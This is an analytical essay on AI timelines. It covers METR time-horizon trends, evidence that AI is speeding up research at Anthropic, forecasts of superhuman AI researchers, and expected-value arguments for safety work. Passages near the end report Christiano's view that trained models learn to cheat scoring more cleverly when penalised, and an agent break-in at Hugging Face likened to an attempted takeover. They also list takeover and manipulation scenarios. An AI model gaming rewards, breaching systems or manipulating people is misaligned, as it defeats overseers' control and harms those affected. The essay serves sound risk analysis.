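This rough method also gives 16 minutes for October, though without the adjustment included in Naam's figure. A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months would have grown by a factor of 3.4 over the same period, so Naam is right that the gap grew at 80% success. At 50%, the horizon on real work grew almost as fast as that benchmark horizon, doubling about every five months.

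If these trends continued, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research, doubling every five months, would reach a working year in late 2030, while the 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly, would take until 2046. Neither date is a serious forecast, because both rest on seven months of data and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks used to calculate it. Google's figure can't settle the matter because Google published data for only one period.

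The simplest reply to Naam is that METR and the companies may time people differently. METR's workers come to each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Naam cites an estimate that an experienced researcher could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's times assume an experienced researcher, this could explain a tenfold gap. Naam answers that his gaps are much bigger than that, but allowing for a tenfold difference would leave factors of only about three and four to explain, or roughly two doublings each.

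Some failures may also be unrelated to the agent's ability. If 15% of tasks were so unclear, or depended on such faulty tools, that nobody could complete them, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would therefore be very short however capable it was. Naam raised OpenAI's figures to allow for this and found that his conclusions changed little.

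Researchers may also delegate different work as the agents improve, and OpenAI warns that this may account for part of its gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The change could make progress look too fast, or too slow if researchers keep the easy jobs and delegate the hard ones. In its first edition in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks, and reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

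A constant gap between benchmark tasks and real work would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. Naam recognises this, so his case depends on slower growth on real work, and the evidence for that is mixed. He has good grounds for doubting forecasts that treat a benchmark hour as equal to an hour of real work. But seven months of data is too little to conclude that the length of real tasks AI can do is growing much more slowly.

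### From software tasks to general ability

METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions and a score that a program can calculate, while most jobs involve other people and results that take judgement to assess. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

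In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points out that the tasks involve no other agents and that mistakes in them rarely have consequences, and he considers METR's sample of human workers small and biased. For a forecast, the sample is a less serious problem than the unrealistic tasks. If METR's workers all took three times as long as typical workers, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The choice of tasks could affect the doubling time, because AI could be improving more slowly at the work METR left out.

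METR has begun to test some of that work. For its November update, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But a doubling time can't be calculated from such ratings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

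The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR experiment on a research problem with a clear score but no obvious way to improve it. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and over about two years they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, the equivalent of two or three days of human work. METR could not distinguish any gains by the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 from noise.

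The same unevenness appears within OpenAI, where agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. AGI has to match people at nearly all cognitive work, so its arrival depends on the abilities that develop last, and an average horizon gives little information about those.

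The best argument for expecting those abilities soon comes from METR's comparison of different fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field that is a thousand times behind software is only about ten doublings behind. If its horizon doubled every four months, it would reach software's present level in 40 months. At seven months per doubling, it would take just under six years. On this reasoning, even the lagging fields could reach year-long tasks by the mid-2030s, well before the 2042 median for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' latest survey.

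That argument works only for abilities that are already growing exponentially. METR could measure growth in those other fields because the results there could be scored. Nobody has comparable measurements for choosing a research direction, running an organisation or dealing with people whose aims conflict, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The trend METR did measure is strong evidence that AI systems will soon complete long software projects whose results a computer can check, but only moderate evidence that AGI will follow soon after. It still makes it hard to defend the view that the chance of AGI by the mid-2030s is negligible. A sceptic would have to identify an ability that most jobs need and explain why progress on it should stay slow while the time horizons METR can measure keep doubling.

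## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forecasts that extend METR's trend assume a roughly constant doubling time. That time may shorten, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. If better AI speeds up that work, past trends understate how quickly AI will improve. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

Suppose AGI is 20 years away without any speedup from AI. If AI doubles the pace of progress once and the new pace holds, AGI arrives in ten years. If the pace also doubles again after each quarter of the work, the four quarters take 30, 15, 7.5 and just under 4 months, and AGI arrives in under five years.

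Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspected that assumptions of this kind explain most of the remaining disagreement about how urgent the danger is. She wrote that many people who worry little about catastrophe have come to expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to change the world. She proposed comparing such views by asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics will make in one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists.

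### When does the loop keep itself going?

AI can help build better AI without setting off runaway growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when this help becomes self-sustaining, so that AI keeps improving faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.

They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the early language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In simplified notation, the acceleration sustains itself if

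s + r × c > 1

The letters c, s and r are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, AI capability rises by c%, and the flow of new improvements changes by s% before counting any help from more capable AI. If capability rises by 1%, that flow rises by r%.

The threshold is 1 because growth speeds up only if the flow of improvements rises by a larger percentage than the stock it adds to. With invented values of 0.4 for s, 0.5 for c and 0.8 for r, the total is 0.8, so each 1% gain in efficiency brings only 0.8% more improvements, and growth gradually fades. If AI becomes more useful in research and r rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

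In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s has been well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more research effort. AI's contribution would have to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Even fully automated research could slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find.

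The value of r can also fall as AI improves, because another part of the work becomes the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the week's work takes 55% as long, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would work only twice as fast. The other half of the week might go to choosing which experiments to run, or waiting for computers to run them. A shortage of data could also hold back progress.

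Using data available in September 2026, the researchers estimated that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual gain had been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If the index rises 15 points in a year, a gain of 15% per point would multiply research productivity by about eight, while 9% would multiply it by about 3.6. The researchers concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" to sustain the acceleration but appeared to be strengthening, and did not rule out that it could become self-sustaining in the near future.

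The 9% is uncertain because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a METR experiment from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust self-reports, and if engineers in 2026 also overestimate their gains, the true figure is below 9%.

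### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

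METR's main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Other ways of doing the analysis gave different answers:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Source |
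|---|---|---|
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| Earlier figure from Anthropic, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) |
| AECI, under alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Bot Mutiny |

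The figure of 1.4 could mean that the doubling is overstated. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did, which could make the comparison with other companies misleading.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The scores of the internal models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace, which thezvi notes one could argue from public models alone. However, outsiders can't test the internal models.

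METR was confident that the computing power used to train models had not started to grow faster. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

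Employees gave much higher figures for their own work in informal Slack polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

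METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

None of this shows that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds. That condition concerns what would happen if inputs such as training compute stopped growing, but training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. A one-time doubling of the pace could also come from a feedback loop that later fades. To tell whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising with each new generation of models.

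### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team also disagreed internally.

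Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to the thresholds in its safety policy.

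Both of his reasons are plausible, but they leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like fast progress. But its public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

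METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

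In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the size and wording of a staff survey, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do the research alone. METR's earlier criticism of Anthropic makes its November judgement more credible, although it can't replace the missing evidence.

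Companies could publish more without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues asked them for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is split between people and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since released figures on how well its basic models predict text and suggested using them to track progress. Similar figures from several companies would show whether Anthropic's acceleration is unusual.

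### From a faster pace to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to bring its forecasts forward. The group's main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than AGI, so AGI would arrive no later than TED-AI.

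The forecasters first worked out how much of the faster pace to credit to AI. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its share is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

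They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in extra research productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
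| Keep only simulated futures in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026 | median of February 2027 |

The last method uses the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures. Unlike the simple extrapolations, it includes the further speed-up as AI automates more research. The February date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because this implied slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations.

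All the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, previously gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The methods mostly agree, but they share much of their evidence. Several build on Anthropic's data or workers' self-reports, and the forecasters say METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their minds. An error in that report would affect more than one row of the table.

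When a measurement contradicts a model this strongly, forecasters should also consider that the measurement may be wrong. As an invented example, suppose they begin with a 4% chance that AI's speed-up is really 1.7 or more, and that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if that were true and 10% of the time if it were not. After seeing the report, they should raise the chance to 20% (0.024 / (0.024 + 0.096)). They may have good reasons to trust METR more than these numbers imply. But filtering the model for a speed-up of 1.7 treats the figure as known, when METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3.

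Lifland and colleagues say their earlier model was wrong but have not settled on why. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors, which they did not expect to change the main conclusions.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. He cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. If this effect multiplies with the others, AI and all other causes would have to explain a factor of about 1.5 rather than 1.9.

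He has no figures for Anthropic's experimental compute, but his reasoning is persuasive. When researchers become more productive, each can make use of more experiments, so a sensible company gives them more computing power. But the company has to buy more chips to expand its experiments, and it can't double its spending on them indefinitely. That limit matters for a forecast, even if one credits AI with this growth too because it made the extra experiments worthwhile.

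Tadepalli expects that experimental compute mattered about as much as direct help from AI. The table applies the AI Futures Project's calculation to several overall speeds, assuming AI caused either 80% or 50% of the increase.

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI, at 80% | Pace due to AI, at half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models would put AI's contribution at or just above the top of that range. The shock in the AI Futures Project's update therefore depends on choosing 1.9 over 1.4 and on METR's guess of 80%.

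Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up individual researchers as much as they claim. He had earlier assumed that it made them seven times as fast. He now calculates that if this were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. His result is consistent with research speed growing with the square root of the number of researchers. A sevenfold gain would then equal the effect of having 49 times as many researchers, so one in 49 of the company's researchers, or about 2%, could work as fast with the models as the full staff could without them.

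OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it concerns a different company. Even so, people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than they do in a Slack poll.

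Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind as evidence. Its newest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, while its figures on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research already determined which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

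His objections weaken the estimate of 1.7 more than the claim that AI is speeding up research. A 10–45% speedup from AI would still bring AGI closer, and it could be the early stage of a loop that grows stronger. But it would not by itself justify expecting SAR in 2027.

### From AI research to everything else

Even a company with a SAR might not have AGI. In the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI is a later milestone in AI research. Tadepalli says that people who expect AGI much later often reject this step because they think progress will depend on things outside the laboratory, such as data from other kinds of work. A system can test an idea for faster training on a computer within hours, but it may take a year to find out whether it can run a school well.

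Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. A strong feedback loop could improve the narrow capabilities without doing the same for the broad ones. Believers in a fast transition can reply that learning from less data is itself an AI research problem, which a superhuman researcher might solve. They may be right, but METR's study of Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because it measured progress towards automating AI research and did not test what would follow.

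The same gap affects the doubling, because METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work, and Naam's figures for real research at OpenAI and Google suggest that the difference could be large. METR acknowledged that the index could overestimate the acceleration because it focuses on checkable tasks, but added that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

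AI research may be one of the easier professions to automate, since much of it consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. If so, it is reasonable to expect SAR some years before AGI. The AI Futures Project considers SAR likely in 2027 but gives TED-AI roughly even odds by the end of that year, which allows for some delay between them. Someone who accepted its date for SAR but doubted that TED-AI would follow so soon could still expect AGI in the 2030s or later.

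### The warnings of November 2026

Several researchers responded to the new evidence with public warnings. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but was speaking for herself. She had no part in its study of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted report.

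Cotra also compared METR's findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. The policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it if overall progress reaches, or seems about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. An overall pace of 1.4 would fall well short unless Anthropic expected a further rise, so her view also depends on METR's higher estimate.

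Paul Christiano described the danger more fully in three lectures that month, again speaking only for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. This could soon produce billions of agents that think faster than people and outperform even the best people at almost everything. He believes that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance that it would take control from humanity would be roughly even.

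Christiano connects this danger to failures developers have already seen. He argues that training produces models that want high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the July break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control. Those missing steps are large, and his estimates are an expert's judgement about a situation nobody has observed. METR's findings support his expectation of faster progress much better than they support his odds of a takeover.

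Some forecasters who doubt the shortest timelines still do not regard the danger as remote. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and both thought that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

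## How likely must AGI be before the work becomes urgent?

Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on the need for a plan because neither of them thought the chance was tiny. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought it was. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs, for example, had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people. Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying he didn't object to committees on the subject, provided he didn't have to join one.

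Ng was claiming both that dangerous AI has almost no chance of arriving in any period people can plan for and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Either claim, if true, would be a good reason to work on something else.

Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. The example shows that a distant date is not enough to justify delay. But it assumes that the asteroid is certain to hit and that engineers could find a way to deflect it. The case would be much harder if the chance of impact were 5% and nobody knew how to deflect the asteroid, so the example doesn't answer either of Ng's claims.

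Russell had a better answer on probability. Hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are putting huge resources into making AI more capable. Effort on that scale makes success more likely, though centuries of alchemy showed that it can't guarantee it. He suggested instead comparing AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

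### Putting numbers on the disagreement

A simple calculation brings the two claims together:

expected lives saved = people at risk × chance of AGI in the period × chance of catastrophe given AGI × share of that risk the work removes

If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of then killing all 8 billion people, work that removes 1% of that risk would save 800,000 lives on average. Only the population figure is close to a measurement. The 20% is roughly what the LEAP experts' answers imply for 2039, and the 5% and 1% are purely illustrative.

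"Expected" here means averaged over many possible futures. The three percentages multiply to 0.01%, so the work saves everybody in one future out of 10,000 and changes nothing in the rest.

| Chance of AGI | Chance of catastrophe given AGI | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 200,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 800,000 |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 2 million |
| 20% | 0.5% | 1% | 80,000 |
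| 20% | 50% | 1% | 8 million |
| 20% | 5% | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 8 million |

Two people who put the chance of AGI at 5% and 50% disagree strongly about dates, but that disagreement changes their estimates of the risk by only a factor of ten. People disagree far more about the chance of catastrophe. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, a web page that collects other people's estimates, lists 0.38% for a group of superforecasters, a median of 5% for AI researchers, and about 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. The highest estimate is more than 200 times the lowest. The comparison is loose, because the questions differed and some of the answers already allow for the chance that AGI never comes, but disagreement about dates alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

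The share of the risk that the work removes is even more uncertain, because nobody can measure it before AGI exists. Well-informed people could defend either 1% or 0.01%. The choice between those figures changes the work's expected benefit by a factor of 100, while the choice between a 5% and a 50% chance of AGI changes it by a factor of 10.

The same calculation gives the minimum probability of AGI at which the work does as much good as other uses of its money and people. If those resources could save 100,000 lives elsewhere, such as in malaria prevention, then with a 5% chance of catastrophe and work that removes 1% of the risk, AGI must be at least 2.5% likely. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, AGI must be at least 25% likely. If the work also removes only 0.1% of the risk, the required probability is 250%, so no forecast of AGI could justify the work on these grounds.

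There is therefore no single probability at which the work becomes urgent. In a January 2026 comment on a post about timelines, Marcus Abramovitch described his own timelines as medium and his estimate of doom as fairly low. The lack of a single threshold explains how he could still rank AI risk among the most important things to work on.

### Planning for the 10% date

Some people have proposed a fixed threshold anyway. In *AGI x-risk timelines*, Greg Colbourn (2022) argued that the deadline for solving alignment should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not a 50% chance. By his rule, a 10% chance within ten years is "crunch time".

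He has good reason to reject the median, because a project that finishes on the median date has an even chance of finishing too late. Those odds would be unacceptable for a flood barrier, and the loss here could be much greater. For the invented forecaster whose median was 2045, the 10% date is the end of 2030, so the rule brings the deadline forward by 15 years.

The choice of 10% is harder to defend. When a reader questioned whether experts agreed on a 10% chance within ten years, Colbourn answered that 6 or 7% would hardly change what he did. A more careful rule would use the chance of AGI in each year, because finishing the work a year earlier helps only if AGI arrives in the year gained. The invented forecaster gives AGI about a 2.5% chance in each year from 2027 to 2030, so she should pay to finish a year earlier if doing so costs less than 2.5% of the loss that the finished work would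 prevent. The yearly chance is 1.3% between 2046 and 2060 and less than 0.5% after that. The reason to hurry therefore weakens gradually, with no sudden change at 10% or 50%.

Early dates may also matter because people would have less time to prepare. Colbourn suspected that this would make AGI within ten years more dangerous than AGI later. If catastrophe is 10% likely after an early arrival and 5% likely after a late one, each percentage point of probability on early arrival adds twice as much to the risk of catastrophe as a point on late arrival.

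In January 2026, Colbourn (2026) applied his rule again in *AI Risk timelines*, putting the chance of AGI that year at 10%. His source combined forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets into a range meant to contain the true date 80% of the time, which leaves about 10% for earlier dates. Since nobody could solve alignment within a year, he no longer asked for it to be ready and instead called for a global treaty to ban superintelligent AI. If AGI could arrive before the research is finished, only measures that work faster can address the danger in time.

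Fergusq, the commenter who disputed Chappell's argument, objected that the forecasts were not about anything so dangerous. One of the Metaculus questions behind them is about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about the meaning of sentences, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game. Colbourn replied that a system able to do all four could probably do much else. Fergusq pointed out that a company could train one network on exactly those four tasks. He was right about the wording, and it matters a great deal for a rule like this, because catastrophe may be far less likely given a system that passes four tests than given AGI.

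The rule would also raise many false alarms. If 10% forecasts are accurate, AGI fails to arrive in nine cases out of ten, and a government that treated each case as an emergency might soon start ignoring the forecasts. A false alarm would do much less damage to research that stays useful whenever AGI arrives than to a treaty that leaders signed because they feared AGI would arrive in a particular year.

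### Is 1% within a few years enough?

Chappell's basic argument works even if the chance of AGI is much lower than 10%. He defines a credible near-term risk as a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. Using the illustrative figures for the risk of catastrophe and the effect of the work, a 1% chance of AGI means the work would save an expected 40,000 lives. That would be a great achievement for a small research programme but a poor return on a very large one.

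When fergusq objected that nobody could usefully study the safety of AGI yet, Chappell answered that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment. His argument therefore includes no estimate of how much of the risk the work would remove. It still supports his first request, which is for further investigation, because that is a sensible response to not knowing whether more work would help. But without such an estimate, the argument can't justify spending large sums on a particular method.

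David Mathers, another commenter, showed how a cautious person might estimate the chance of AGI in the coming decade. Such a person might start with a 25% chance within a century, which averages 2.5% a decade, then divide that by five to allow for all the reasons to think AGI is not close. Mathers thought the resulting 0.5% was still enough to worry about. With the illustrative figures, a 0.5% chance gives 20,000 expected lives, so whether he is right depends on how much the work costs.

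### Reasons that do not need a sudden takeover

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a blog post that society's main reason to worry about AI now was "foom", a scenario in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it takes over the world. The computer engineer Wei Dai answered with *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. A disjunctive case is one in which any of several reasons would do. Dai gave four that hold even if many AI systems develop side by side:

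- Property rights may not protect people from AI systems that are far more capable than they are.
- Building aligned AI may cost more than building unaligned AI, so aligned systems could struggle to compete if the others come first.
- AI's control of the economy may grow slowly by a machine's standards but too quickly for people to solve alignment in time.
- Very capable AI may learn to manipulate what people believe and value, even if their property is safe.

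The chance of AGI still matters, because these four reasons concern the chance of catastrophe once very capable AI exists. If each route had a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe and the four were independent, the total would be nearly 8%. They are probably not independent, since each needs AI to outclass people by a wide margin. If either all four happened or none did, the total would still be 2%.

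*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) similarly distinguishes at least six serious arguments and notes that a person can believe any one without the others. Although the arguments overlap, refuting one therefore doesn't refute the rest.

Other writers build a chain of premises that must all be true. *The Basic Case For Doom* has four, and someone who gives each a 50% chance gets about 6% for all four. Chains like this can easily produce numbers that are too low, because the truth of one premise may be a reason to expect the next, so later premises should get higher probabilities than they would alone. Giving each premise 75% raises the result to 32%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected that this "multiple-stage fallacy" explained why the report's estimate was so much lower than his own. A disjunctive case can produce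 a number that is too high if a writer counts one worry several times under different names.

In the discussion under his post, Dai gave a further reason for urgency even if AGI is a century or more away. The safest approaches to alignment seem to require answers to hard philosophical questions, which might take just as long to find. If so, the relevant probability is that of AGI within a century, which most forecasters consider high.

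Hanson doubted that solving philosophical problems would help much. He expected useful work to begin once people could see what the relevant systems looked like, and thought a few people should keep watch until then. Christiano estimated at the time that there was a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty, which Hanson called "crazy extreme". Dai's century-long argument would hold even if Hanson were right about the dates, but not if he were right about the philosophical problems.

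### Can small numbers justify anything?

A critic can fairly ask whether the case for AI safety is a version of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, with an enormous loss making up for an invented probability. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to save a thousand trillion lives by magic if you give him £5. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected result is a thousand lives saved. Nobody should pay him, even though no charity can offer as much for £5.

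The illustrative figures are far from the mugger's case. They give the work a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference, and people fasten their seat belts against much smaller risks on every journey. Engineers at nuclear power stations also work hard to prevent accidents they consider very unlikely. The mugger comparison becomes closer if each percentage is smaller. With a 0.1% chance of AGI, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and work that removes 0.1% of the risk, the chance of making a difference is one in a billion. The expected number of lives saved is then eight, so even taken at face value, the calculation no longer justifies much work.

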